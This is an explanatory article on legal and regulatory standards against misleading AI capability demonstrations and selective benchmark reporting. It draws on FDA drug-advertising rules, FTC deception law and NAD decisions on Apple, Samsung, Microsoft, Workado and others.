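# Standards against misleading AI demonstrations and selective reporting of AI capabilities

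## Capability claims and the rules for promoting drugs

AI developers use videos, test scores, safety reports and interviews to tell the public what their systems can do. A *capability claim* is any statement, image, video or score from which an audience infers what an AI system can or cannot do. Such a claim can be accurate in every detail and still mislead people.

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that books travel. It posts a two-minute video in which the assistant finds a flight, reserves a hotel and pays for both. The caption truthfully reads "Unedited. No human help." But the company filmed forty attempts, of which the assistant completed two, and posted the better one. A viewer will reasonably conclude that the assistant can book a trip, though customers should expect it to fail about nineteen times in twenty.

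The *net impression* of a presentation is the message that a reasonable member of the audience takes from the whole of it, including what it implies. Here the net impression is false, although the words are true. The company engaged in *best-of-n reporting*, which means publishing the best of several runs, variants or takes without disclosing how many there were. The undisclosed total, forty, is the *denominator*. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.05 and n = 40, that is about 87 percent, so a company whose product fails 95 percent of the time can still expect to get a video of it succeeding.

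### Where the claims appear and who relies on them

Developers have the most freedom with video, because an editor can cut the waiting time, leave out failures and tidy up the instructions, as Google did in its 2023 Gemini video. A presenter can't edit a live demonstration but can still choose the task and rehearse it.

Much of the competition between developers takes place through tables of benchmark scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Elicitation* is the term for the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that testers use to draw performance out of a model. It varies between tests and strongly affects scores. For example, a model might solve 40 percent of a set of programming problems when it gets one try at each, and 60 percent when it can run its own code and have ten tries. Both scores are real, but a reader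 can learn very little about which model is better from a table that sets the 60 beside a rival's one-try score of 50.

A *model report*, also called a system card or model card, is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. It is often the only public account of what the developer found when testing for dangerous abilities, and the developer usually chose both the tests and the wording.

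Executives also make capability claims in interviews, in testimony and to shareholders. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a law-firm review of recent enforcement, advises companies to check pitch decks, earnings-call scripts and securities filings for such claims, as well as their websites. The review separates statements about plans ("we are working on") from statements in the present tense ("our platform can do"). A company needs evidence about the current product before it makes a present-tense claim. Executives easily switch between the two, and listeners may not notice the change.

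A claim about what an AI system can do may reach several audiences, who use it differently. Buyers want to know whether the system will do a particular job, and investors want to know whether it will earn money. Legislators use such claims to decide whether AI needs new rules and how soon. Safety researchers use published results to decide which dangers to study, and they seldom have the developer's data to check those results against. A footnote about the number of attempts may be enough for a researcher but useless to a buyer, who won't read it.

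### Overstatement and understatement

Overstating what AI can do is the familiar kind of misreporting, because it sells products and raises money. Regulators and lawyers call it "AI washing". Fleischaker lists the patterns that recur in cases before the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body that reviews advertising: companies advertise unreleased features, stage demonstrations that imply performance the AI cannot deliver consistently, and claim productivity gains based on users' impressions instead of measurements. AI washing also misleads investors. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, began bringing cases against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI.

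Understatement is harder to spot. In AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. A developer that reports poor performance at this task may lose some sales, but outsiders also see less risk and press less for tighter security, outside testing or legislation. This delays precautions, possibly until after an accident.

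A developer can understate a dangerous ability without falsifying any numbers. It can test for the ability with a single short prompt, no tools and a small computing budget, then report that the model failed. The report would be accurate but a poor guide to what a determined user could get from the model. The same developer may have used every tool and many attempts on the programming benchmark at the front of the same report. The weak testing may not be deliberate. Good elicitation takes skill and time, and a team working towards a launch date may stop early, which leaves readers just as misinformed.

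A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also tells investors and future customers that the model is very powerful, which is what they hope to hear. The statement may be sincere, but an outsider cannot tell from it alone whether it is caution, advertising or both. Such a claim therefore needs evidence as much as a flattering one does, even though it appears to go against the company's interest. The legal term for this evidence is *substantiation*, meaning the support a company must have for a claim before making it.

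### How the United States regulates drug promotion

Prescription drugs pose an older version of the same problem. A patient who recovers cannot easily tell whether the drug was responsible, and the company selling it has run most of the tests. American law addresses this by tying the company's advertising to a document that a regulator has approved.

Before a company may sell a new drug, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. To show that it works, the company needs "substantial evidence", which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Experts must be able to conclude from those investigations, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will have the effect its maker claims under the conditions of use stated in the labeling. Evidence that a drug helps adults with one disease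 therefore does not justify a claim about children or about another disease.

This review produces the *approved label*, the statement of the drug's uses, effects and risks that FDA has approved. The label includes the detailed prescribing information written for doctors, not just the sticker on the bottle. FDA must refuse an application if the proposed label is false or misleading in any particular.

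FDA then judges advertising against the label. Under *21 CFR Part 202*, FDA's regulation on prescription drug advertisements, an advertisement for a newly approved drug may not recommend or suggest a use that is not in the label. It must give a true summary of side effects, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug) and effectiveness. It must also have *fair balance*, presenting risks with depth and prominence comparable to the benefits. FDA considers typography, layout, contrast, headlines and white space when judging prominence, so an advertisement can break the rule by putting accurate risk information in small grey type under a large photograph.

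FDA uses Ovide, a lotion for head lice, as an example in its educational material on drug promotion. The maker put out a book that correctly presented the lotion as a treatment for head lice but did not mention its risks. FDA treated the omission as a violation because it suggested that the lotion was safer than anyone had shown it to be.

The regulation also lists twenty misleading practices that make an advertisement unlawful and another thirteen that may do so, depending on the case. Several concern the handling of research. A company may not imply that a study reflects larger or more general experience with the drug than it does. It may not select from the literature only the reports that found few side effects. It risks a violation if it searches its data after the fact for findings that the study does not soundly support, or if it draws a graph whose unlabeled axes mislead.

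Pictures count as claims in drug advertising. FDA's consumer guide, *Basics of Drug Ads*, describes the "reminder" advertisement, which names a drug but not its use and so is allowed to leave out the risks. A reminder advertisement for an asthma drug should not include a drawing of lungs, because the drawing implies what the drug does. FDA does not allow ordinary reminder advertisements for drugs whose labels carry the most serious warnings.

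A full drug label is too long to read out in a thirty-second television or radio advertisement. A broadcast advertisement must therefore state the most important risks, but it may direct the audience elsewhere for the rest, such as to a website or a doctor. FDA calls this referral "adequate provision". Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that in September 2025 FDA announced plans to write a new rule closing what it now regards as a loophole.

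Drug companies generally do not need FDA's permission before they advertise. They must file their promotional material with FDA when they begin to use it, and the Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP), which polices drug promotion for FDA, can object afterwards by letter. The office works from the statute, the regulation and a body of guidance, not all of which is final. FDA's *OPDP Regulatory Information* lists seventeen guidance documents, and the one on presenting risk information has been a draft since 2009.

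### Why Congress wrote these rules

Federal regulation of drug advertisements is older than this system. Earl Kintner, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told drug advertisers in January 1961 that the FTC had issued its first formal order against a deceptive drug advertisement in 1918. Kintner (1961), in *Current Drug Advertising*, traced the agency's regulation of these advertisements to its general power over unfair methods of competition. The FDA then reviewed new drugs under a 1938 law, but only for safety, so a manufacturer did not have to prove that a drug worked.

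Two things changed this. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices, which over ten months came to focus largely on how drug companies marketed their products. Then came thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad but that FDA had never approved for sale in the United States. According to *Part III*, a chapter of FDA's own history, the narrowly averted disaster compelled passage of the new law.

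The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, usually called the Kefauver-Harris amendments, required proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. FDA also had to assess the effectiveness of drugs already introduced since 1938. The law moved the regulation of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to FDA, so one agency now judged both the evidence for a drug and the advertisements that drew on it. The FTC continued to regulate advertising for over-the-counter drugs. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the law does not let FDA require companies to get an advertisement's content approved in advance.

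Drug companies aimed this advertising mostly at doctors. Ruge, in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*, a law article from later in the 1960s, put the industry's spending on promotion at an estimated $750 million a year, or $3,000 for every doctor in the country, and observed that a new drug could come into wide use within weeks of its launch. Congress's rules therefore protected trained professionals who were short of time and depended on the seller for news, as well as naive consumers.

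### The general law of deceptive advertising

Most products, including general-purpose AI models, have no approved label, and their advertising falls under a much shorter rule. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, titled *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* in the U.S. Code, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and directs the FTC to prevent them.

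Congress did not define "deceptive". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) drew a test from its past cases. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the company actually deceived anyone. The travel video would risk being found deceptive under this test because the company omitted thirty-eight failures, a reasonable viewer would take the one success as typical, and few people would pay for the assistant if they knew.

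The FTC already applies Section 5 to AI products. In September 2024 it announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, and Fleischaker counts more than a dozen further cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites one order concerning DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". Many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, and the FTC holds those to the same standard as claims made to consumers.

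Since a presidential order on AI, the FTC has taken what Holland & Knight (2026) call a "dual approach": it has pulled back from cases about what AI products can actually do, but it still pursues companies for false statements about those capabilities. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed to go further. Under its draft policy statement, a company that secretly steers its system's answers towards ideological ends could be deceiving customers, because it has explicitly or implicitly led them to expect a system suited to the task.

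An FDA reviewer can compare a drug advertisement with the approved label. An FTC lawyer enforcing Section 5 has no such document, and must work out in each case what the company conveyed and whether the product matches it. The 1983 test also depends on how a claim affects consumers' choices. It suits the travel video well but is a less obvious fit for a model report that understates a danger, since the people most likely to rely on the report may be legislators and researchers who are not buying anything.

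## What a claim and its disclaimer tell the audience

Without an approved label to compare an AI advertisement with, a reviewer has to start by listing everything the advertisement conveyed to its audience. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the American advertising industry set up in 1971 to regulate itself, does this routinely. It hears complaints from competitors, opens its own inquiries, and publishes its decisions with the reasons for them. NAD can only recommend changes, but Apple, Samsung, Microsoft and the maker of an AI baby monitor all said in 2025 that they would comply.

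Decisions by the National Advertising Division (NAD) begin by listing an advertisement's *express claims*, which are its words and pictures, and its *implied claims*, which are the conclusions an audience is likely to draw from them. In *Apple Intelligence* (2025), the express claims include the heading "Apple Intelligence. Available Now." The implied claims include the message that a commercial showed the Siri assistant as it worked at the time. A company must be able to support all of these claims, including any it did not intend. An implied claim counts even if it is only one of several reasonable readings, as NAD held in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

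Here is such a list for the video of the travel assistant, which completed two bookings in forty attempts.

| Message | Where the viewer gets it | True? | Likely to affect a purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant booked this trip without human help | Express: caption and footage | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody cut the footage | Express: caption | Yes | A little |
| The assistant can usually book a trip | Implied: one smooth success, no failures | No | Yes |
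| It will work for the viewer's own trips | Implied: an ordinary-looking request | Unknown | Yes |
| It is safe to give it a payment card | Implied: footage of the payment | Unknown | Yes |

The last column shows which messages are material. The "unknown" rows are nearly as bad for the company as the false one, because the company needed evidence before making the claim. The caption supports only the two messages that were already true.

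The same exercise works on statements that play down an ability. If a model report says "the model solved none of our twenty hacking tasks", a legislator will probably infer that a determined user couldn't get the model to solve them either. That inference is the material message, and a weak test does not support it.

NAD will consider a reliable survey of how consumers read an advertisement. Without one, its staff judge for themselves how consumers would read it. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Microsoft, for example, accepted NAD's recommendations but disagreed about what its own phrasing had implied.

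### Reasonable readers and puffery

Claims are judged by how an ordinary member of the audience would understand them, someone who is neither unusually gullible nor an expert and who discounts some exaggeration. When AT&T advertised "Learn how everyone gets iPhone 16 Pro on us", NAD accepted that reasonable consumers expect some limits on "everyone". An appeal panel still recommended a change because the line gave a false impression of who was eligible, according to *National Advertising Review Board Recommends AT&T Modify...* (2025) from BBB National Programs, which runs NAD.

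*Puffery* is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it as fact. A company needs no evidence for it. BBB National Programs' *NAD Finds 'Best. TV. Ever.' Is Puffery* (2019) covers several LG television claims that Samsung had challenged. NAD let LG keep "Best. TV. Ever." but recommended that it drop "Perfect Color". Engineers can measure how accurately a screen reproduces color, but it is hard to imagine a measurement that would settle which television is the best ever.

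A superlative can be a factual claim rather than puffery. Samsung called one of its products "the industry's smartest fridge", often near descriptions of its AI features. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025) reports that the National Advertising Division (NAD) read this as a factual claim to be ahead of competitors in both connected technology and AI. NAD found the claim supported because it judged Samsung's app and home hub to be unique.

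One way to tell puffery from a factual claim is to ask whether a test could show the statement to be false. "A delightful new way to work" is puffery, but "Never loses track of your project" is a factual claim because a buyer could catch the assistant losing track. "PhD-level reasoning" is harder to classify because it sounds like a boast. But developers publish scores on tests of graduate-level science, and a buyer may well conclude that the model is reliable on difficult technical questions, so a company would be wise to treat the phrase as factual.

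### Four AI products

Apple advertised AI features as available before they were. It announced the features in June 2024 and launched the iPhone 16 that September. Its web page had the words "Available Now" above descriptions of image-making tools, sorted notifications, ChatGPT inside Siri, and a Siri that could understand the screen and act across apps. None of these features worked on the phone at launch. Apple released the image tools and ChatGPT on December 11, 2024, and the notifications on March 31, 2025. It still had not released the new Siri functions when NAD closed the case in April 2025.

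The National Advertising Division (NAD) found that readers would take "Available Now" to cover everything listed below it. Apple pointed to its press releases, its support pages, and a footnote leading to small print, where Apple stated that some features would come "in the coming months". NAD rejected all of these because the small print was far from the claims, the claims did not link to the other pages, and all of the disclosures contradicted the heading. It held that any limit on availability must be part of the main claim. It also gave Apple no credit for delivering some of the features later, because a company must be able to support a claim when it makes it.

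Apple put a bold line under the description of each missing Siri feature, saying that the feature was in development and would come with a future software update, and NAD accepted this. Apple also withdrew its "More Personal Siri" commercial, so NAD never ruled on it. The same launch claims led to a consumer class action, which Apple moved to settle.

Samsung advertised that its refrigerator's camera "automatically recognizes" what is in the fridge, so that owners "always know" what they have. Mon's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, a lawyer's guide to NAD's AI cases, reports that the system could recognize 37 foods, and only when they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. An owner who relied on the system could therefore buy more of a food that was already in the fridge.

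Mon takes "always" and "automatically" to mean that there are no limits worth mentioning. That is a natural reading, but NAD did not endorse it. Samsung agreed to change the wording during the inquiry, and BBB National Programs states that NAD did not review these claims on their merits. NAD will treat the claims as though it had recommended the change, which binds Samsung but gives other companies no ruling to follow.

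Sources also disagree about the number of foods. Jacobs's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* and KBB's trade report *Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator with AI Vision Inside* both give 33. Samsung later gave a total of up to 37 fresh foods plus 50 packaged ones that it had registered in advance. Perhaps the company added foods over time. Software changes after people buy it, so a figure for what it can do is hard to check without a version and a date.

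The baby monitor case depended on what parents would do with the product. Horizon Brands sold a camera that could detect laughing, crying, standing and movement across a "virtual fence". It advertised the camera as "ensuring their safety by alerting you instantly" and told parents they could "rest easy". In the company's internal tests, the monitor averaged about 89 percent accuracy for laughing, 78 percent for crying and 90 percent for the fence, according to BBB National Programs (2025). The face-based features worked only when the baby was in the frame and at the right distance. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims*, a law firm's commentary, adds that NAD criticized the limited sample and seemed concerned that it had not seen the test method.

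NAD found that parents could take the advertising as an assurance of safety, although the monitor could only give them information to act on. It recommended that the company drop "ensure" and "rest easy" and clearly disclose the limits on detecting emotion and motion. Even a well-supported 90 percent figure would not have justified the safety message. If the figure means that the monitor catches nine crossings in ten, and misses are independent, the monitor has about a 65 percent chance of missing at least one of ten crossings (1 − 0.9^10).

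Makers of fall detectors have used accuracy figures in a similar way. Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* quotes Kami Vision's promise of "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". But 99% accuracy does not rule out false alerts. A camera that judged one ten-second clip after another would make 8,640 judgments a day, and if it were wrong about 1 percent of them, it could raise about 86 false alarms. Kami Vision had stopped selling the product and dropped the claims, so NAD did not analyze them. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* reports that in August 2026 NAD closed another case, on SafelyYou, which claimed to detect falls "with over 99% accuracy".

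Microsoft's case is the most instructive of the four because NAD found some undisclosed limits material and others not. Microsoft advertised Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, PowerPoint and its other office programs, as "working seamlessly across all your data" and helping people "in the flow of work". A chatbot in Copilot, then called Business Chat, could read a company's files but could produce only text. To get a document or slides, users had to paste that text into Word or PowerPoint.

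NAD looked up "seamlessly" and "flow" in a dictionary and decided that readers would expect uninterrupted work with fewer manual steps. It also concluded that, because Microsoft called the assistant "Copilot" everywhere, customers would not necessarily realize that Business Chat did less than Copilot in Word. Microsoft's customer feedback showed no such confusion, but NAD considered that evidence limited. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any material limits on Business Chat.

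The National Advertising Division (NAD) also found that the claims implied Copilot had no material limits on the size, type or number of files. Copilot could summarize up to 80,000 words and rewrite up to 3,000, but Microsoft disclosed these limits only on support pages that the claims did not link to. NAD still did not ask for a correction. Microsoft's records showed that few customers complained about the limits and few files exceeded them in a typical work week.

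This is a sensible use of evidence, but those records came from people who had already bought the product, some of whom may have learned to avoid long documents. A law firm deciding whether to buy might have cared a good deal about long documents. Frequency is also a poor guide when a failure is rare but serious. An assistant that deleted the wrong folder once in ten thousand tasks would draw very few complaints. FDA's drug-advertising regulation handles this better. It requires an advertisement to reveal facts that are material in light of its claims, and also facts that are material to the consequences of using the drug, a requirement that, applied to AI, would cover the deleted folder.

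Microsoft had also advertised that 67, 70 and 75 percent of users "say they are more productive" over 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. These figures came from a survey of 885 business users who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. NAD held that, even with the word "say", readers would take the exact percentages and periods as a measurement of productivity rather than of users' feelings. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. The percentages may also mislead because they seem to come from different people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and anyone who found it useless had probably stopped.

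Microsoft argued that its real audience was managers who could question a sales representative during a purchase process that typically took nine months. NAD replied that the public website also attracted business buyers without technical training, and that a later conversation cannot correct a misleading claim that started the purchase.

### What a disclaimer can repair

Apple and Microsoft both relied on accurate information that they had published elsewhere. FDA's regulation does not let drug companies do this even within a single advertisement. Under 21 CFR 202.1(e)(3)(i), a true statement about side effects or effectiveness in one part of an advertisement does not correct a misleading statement in another. If a headline misleads because it lacks a qualification, the headline must include it. The qualification can be short if each page also points prominently to the fuller explanation.

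Under this rule, an AI company could not print "Books your whole trip" with a disclaimer, but could print "Booked the whole trip in 2 of 40 tests" with a link to the details.

A company can put a warning in the right place and still make it hard to take in. Congress dealt with this in 2007, when it required television and radio advertisements for prescription drugs to present their major risks in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) finally defined the phrase, and companies had until November 2024 to comply. The definition has five elements, which transfer easily to a video about AI:

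1. The company must use language that consumers readily understand. An AI developer would write "it often stops before paying" instead of "performance degrades on long-horizon tasks".
2. The spoken warning must be at least as easy to understand as the rest of the soundtrack in volume, articulation and pace. A narrator can't describe the product slowly and then rush through its failures.
3. On television, the company must give the warning in speech and text at the same time. The text can be a full transcript or the key phrases word for word, and must start and end at about the same time as the speech.
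4. The size, style, contrast and position of the text must make it easy to read.
5. While the warning runs, the advertisement may not include sounds or pictures that are likely to interfere with understanding it. A developer could not play its most impressive clip while the narrator lists what the system gets wrong.

The rule governs how a company presents the major risks and does not change which ones it must include. FDA's economic analysis, published under the same title, estimated the cost to industry at about $31 million a year (range roughly $15 million to $47 million). It described the benefits to viewers but did not quantify them.

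An advertisement can meet these five standards and still be unacceptable, because FDA also judges its net impression. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* (2026), a review of recent FDA letters to drug companies, finds that the agency has considered both whether an advertiser technically disclosed a risk and whether the rest of the presentation made that risk seem unimportant. According to the review, music, pacing, imagery and the order of scenes can all have this effect. The review treats this approach as firmer enforcement of the existing legal standard rather than a new one. The Gemini video's brief on-screen note that Google had shortened the sequences would do badly under this approach.

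### Experiments on how people read advertisements

FDA researchers have tested some of these assumptions on the public. *FDA studies consumer perception of DTC drug ads* (Schneider, 2021) describes three of their studies.

In a randomized experiment, more than 1,800 people aged 60 or over saw advertisements for two invented drugs, one for a skin disease and one for an eye disease. Some participants saw no picture of the drug's effect, some saw an accurate picture, and some saw one that exaggerated it. The text described the benefit either in general terms or with numbers from the supposed trials. For both drugs, people who saw the exaggerated picture were more likely to overestimate how well the drug worked. Numbers improved understanding and in some cases counteracted the effect of the misleading picture.

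This supports counting pictures as claims and suggests that a precise number works better as a correction than a general caution. A viewer of the travel video can calculate a rate from "2 of 40" but not from "Results may vary."

Another experiment tested whether people notice deception. The researchers built websites for two invented drugs, varying the number of deceptive claims on one and how openly false the claims were on the other. Most participants detected the deception. But more than a third of consumers and a quarter of primary care physicians who saw five deceptive claims or tactics for a pain drug reported no inaccuracies, as did half of the physicians who saw explicitly false information. Professional training seems to help less than one might hope, which supports NAD's refusal to accept the sophistication of Microsoft's buyers as an excuse.

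The third study was about measurement. The researchers tested 97 survey questions about a drug's risks and benefits on more than 7,500 adults and kept 21 that worked reliably. In one, people rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to experience at least one side effect.

None of the three studies involved AI, and the effects could well be larger or smaller for AI products. A drug advertisement can show only an actor who looks healthy, whereas an AI demonstration shows the product doing its job. Viewers may reasonably treat the demonstration as stronger evidence, in which case a hand-picked success would mislead them more.

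A developer could find out by running the same kind of experiment on its own video. It would show the travel video to one randomly chosen group and the same video with "2 of 40 attempts succeeded" on the screen to another. It would then ask everyone how many times in a hundred the assistant would book their trip. If the first group's average answer were 80, those viewers would have overestimated the success rate by an average of 75 percentage points despite the truthful caption. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much of that error the disclosure removed. Such a survey would also give NAD better evidence than its own intuition.

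### How much disclosure is too much

Under "adequate provision", broadcast drug advertisements can state only the major risks and refer people elsewhere for the rest. FDA's plan to end this arrangement has started an argument about how much an advertisement must contain. Without it, FDA's existing regulation would require the advertisement itself to summarize all the necessary information about side effects and contraindications, which is a long list for many drugs.

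The argument for ending the arrangement is about incentives. FDA observed in 2023 that drug companies have ample commercial reasons to present their products favorably, but that those reasons do not ensure that they explain the drawbacks clearly. A company allowed to move most of the risk information to a website will probably do so, and many viewers will never go there. NAD distrusted Apple's separate support pages for a similar reason.

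Opponents say that the change would amount to a ban. RAPS's *Experts*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports their view that companies would stop advertising because airtime for a drug's full safety profile would cost too much. They also warn that many consumers would find the longer advertisements hard to understand. When FDA consulted on its five-part test, however, a few people asked it to ban all consumer advertising of prescription drugs because they believed this would lower prices and spending.

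Both sides think viewers miss information about risks, one because companies put it elsewhere and the other because viewers would get too much of it at once. For AI claims, materiality is a sensible test of what to show on screen. The failure rate belongs there with the success, because it would change most viewers' minds about the main claim. The full list of test tasks, the settings and the record of each attempt can go behind a link, but a company does harm if it puts the failure rate there too.

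### A one-screen facts box

The material facts about a model can usually fit into a small table. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin proposed a similar table for medicines, the "drug facts box", which gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. The sample below is for the travel assistant, and all its figures are invented.

| Travel assistant, version 1.0 | Company tests, March 2026 |
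|---|---|
| Task | Find a flight and a hotel and pay for both, from one typed request |
| Success | **2 of 40 attempts** (likely range: 1 to 17 in 100) |
| People doing the same task on ordinary websites | 38 of 40 |
| Failures | Stopped before paying: 35. **Paid for the wrong trip: 3** |
| Conditions | One try per request, no human help, requests in English, one traveler |
| No test results for | Group trips, changes, refunds |
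| The video | The better of the two successes |
| Every attempt, with settings | Link |

The range is there because forty attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 40 is about 0.6 to 17 percent. The comparison with people shows that the task is not unusually hard. The failures need their own row because an assistant that gives up wastes a few minutes of its user's time, while one that books the wrong trip may cost the user hundreds of dollars.

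A box for a dangerous ability would need the same rows and one more. If testers report that a model failed to break into a computer network, they should list the tools, computing budget and number of tries they gave it under "Conditions", and add a row stating whether more of these would probably have changed the result.

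## The evidence to hold before making a claim

The amount of evidence a company must hold before making a factual claim depends on the product and the claim. The FTC requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis", while the FDA requires "substantial evidence" from drug makers, which is usually much harder to get. Only the FTC's standard applies to AI products in general.

### A reasonable basis

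The FTC's standard comes from a 1972 case against Pfizer over a product for minor burns and sunburn. The FTC reaffirmed the standard in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. It explained that when a company makes an objective claim about its product, customers assume the company has grounds for it, and would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. A company that makes a claim without grounds therefore breaks the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

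To decide how much evidence is reasonable, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A modest test would be enough for an assistant that suggests restaurants, since a bad dinner is a small loss. An assistant that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations needs far more testing, because a missed drug interaction could kill someone.

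The cost factor should usually favor more testing by AI companies, because a developer can often run a software assistant through a thousand tasks overnight, while a clinical trial takes years. The exceptions are tests that need skilled people to do the same tasks or grade the results. The expert factor is harder to apply because AI researchers have no agreement on what proves that an assistant can do an accountant's job comparable to cardiologists' broad agreement on what proves that a drug prevents heart attacks.

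Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim has limited use. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek, but a company may not create entirely new support for a claim because its original support was inadequate. Suppose the travel company ran a thousand bookings after someone complained, and 950 succeeded. The FTC might well decide not to bring a case, but the video would still have been unlawful when it appeared.

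### Substantial evidence and the POM Wonderful case

An AI tester can copy features of the FDA's "adequate and well-controlled" studies. A control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and in a double-blind study neither patients nor investigators know who is getting the drug. In an AI test, the control might be an older model or a person doing the same tasks. The tester can draw tasks at random instead of picking them, and can hide from the graders which system produced each answer.

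The FDA typically expects two large controlled trials before it approves a new drug, according to Boranian (2015), a lawyer writing about drug litigation. The FTC tried to require the same number of trials from a seller of pomegranate juice.

POM Wonderful had spent more than $35 million on research and advertised that its juice and pills could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In one study described in the federal appeals court's opinion, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015), ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year, and a measure of plaque fell by "up to 30%". Two larger randomized studies, of 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference from a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure and left out the two larger studies.

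The FTC ordered POM to stop making any claim about treating or preventing disease unless it had at least two randomized, controlled human trials. In 2015 the court upheld the finding of deception and agreed that POM needed at least one such trial, but it struck down the blanket requirement for two. The First Amendment required the FTC to show a "reasonable fit" between its rule and the goal of preventing deception. The court gave the example of a hypothetical large, flawless trial that every expert accepted as conclusive and that years of other research supported. Under the FTC's rule, POM could not have advertised that result unless it misleadingly called the evidence inconclusive.

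The FTC's own experts also undercut the rule by testifying that the heart claims needed two trials but that one could be enough for the other two diseases. The court still allowed the FTC to require two trials if it gave reasons tied to the particular claim.

For AI, the ruling supports rules that specify the kind of evidence over rules that set a number of tests. However, part of the court's reasoning applies less strongly to AI. The court worried that the cost of a second trial would keep true and useful information from the public, but running an automated test again may cost very little. A regulator could therefore more easily justify requiring every AI benchmark result to be repeated.

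The court also distinguished two kinds of claim. An *efficacy claim*, such as "Our assistant books trips," states that a product works, and the six factors determine how much evidence the company needs. An *establishment claim*, such as "Proven to book trips," suggests that science has shown that the product works. If an establishment claim names the evidence ("tests show 95 percent accuracy"), the company must have that evidence. If it only suggests scientific proof, the company must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists.

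POM called some of its studies "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The FTC found that these words did not change the message, partly because "promising" is praise. An AI company that calls a result "an early research preview" and then describes it in glowing terms has the same problem. POM could have used weaker evidence if it had plainly disclosed the limits of the research.

### Workado's 98 percent

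Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and told customers that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. For about a year, it offered unlimited use for $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in final form in August 2025, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with nothing from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The advertised figure came from the students' tests on academic writing. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, and the company never tested the tool on that.

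The students had also tested other kinds of writing and published the results. On non-academic text, the model's best overall accuracy, counting human and AI writing together, was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. If both figures came from the same test and half the texts were by AI, the model must have classified about 96 percent of the human texts correctly (0.5 × 53.2 + 0.5 × 95.8 = 74.5).

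The FTC blurred this difference in its April 2025 press release, which gave 53 percent as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. The complaint's remark that the tool did "barely better than a coin toss" is fair only for AI-written text, since a coin toss would also mislabel half of human-written text. The case against Workado doesn't depend on the press release's error, because even 74.5 percent is far below the claimed 98 percent. A marketer who wanted to know whether a detector would flag AI-written copy would also care most about the 53 percent figure.

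Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts twenty years and includes no payment. Workado may not make a claim about how well any of its AI detectors works unless it has competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats the claim. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must weigh it alongside all other relevant evidence. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file compliance reports.

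Any AI company could use the order's list of records as a checklist. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, and record why it chose each measure, how it kept training data out of the test, and why it thinks the test data suit the product's expected uses. It must also keep tests, demonstrations and customer complaints that cast doubt on a claim. Checking whether the test data suited the product's expected uses would have quickly revealed the original mistake.

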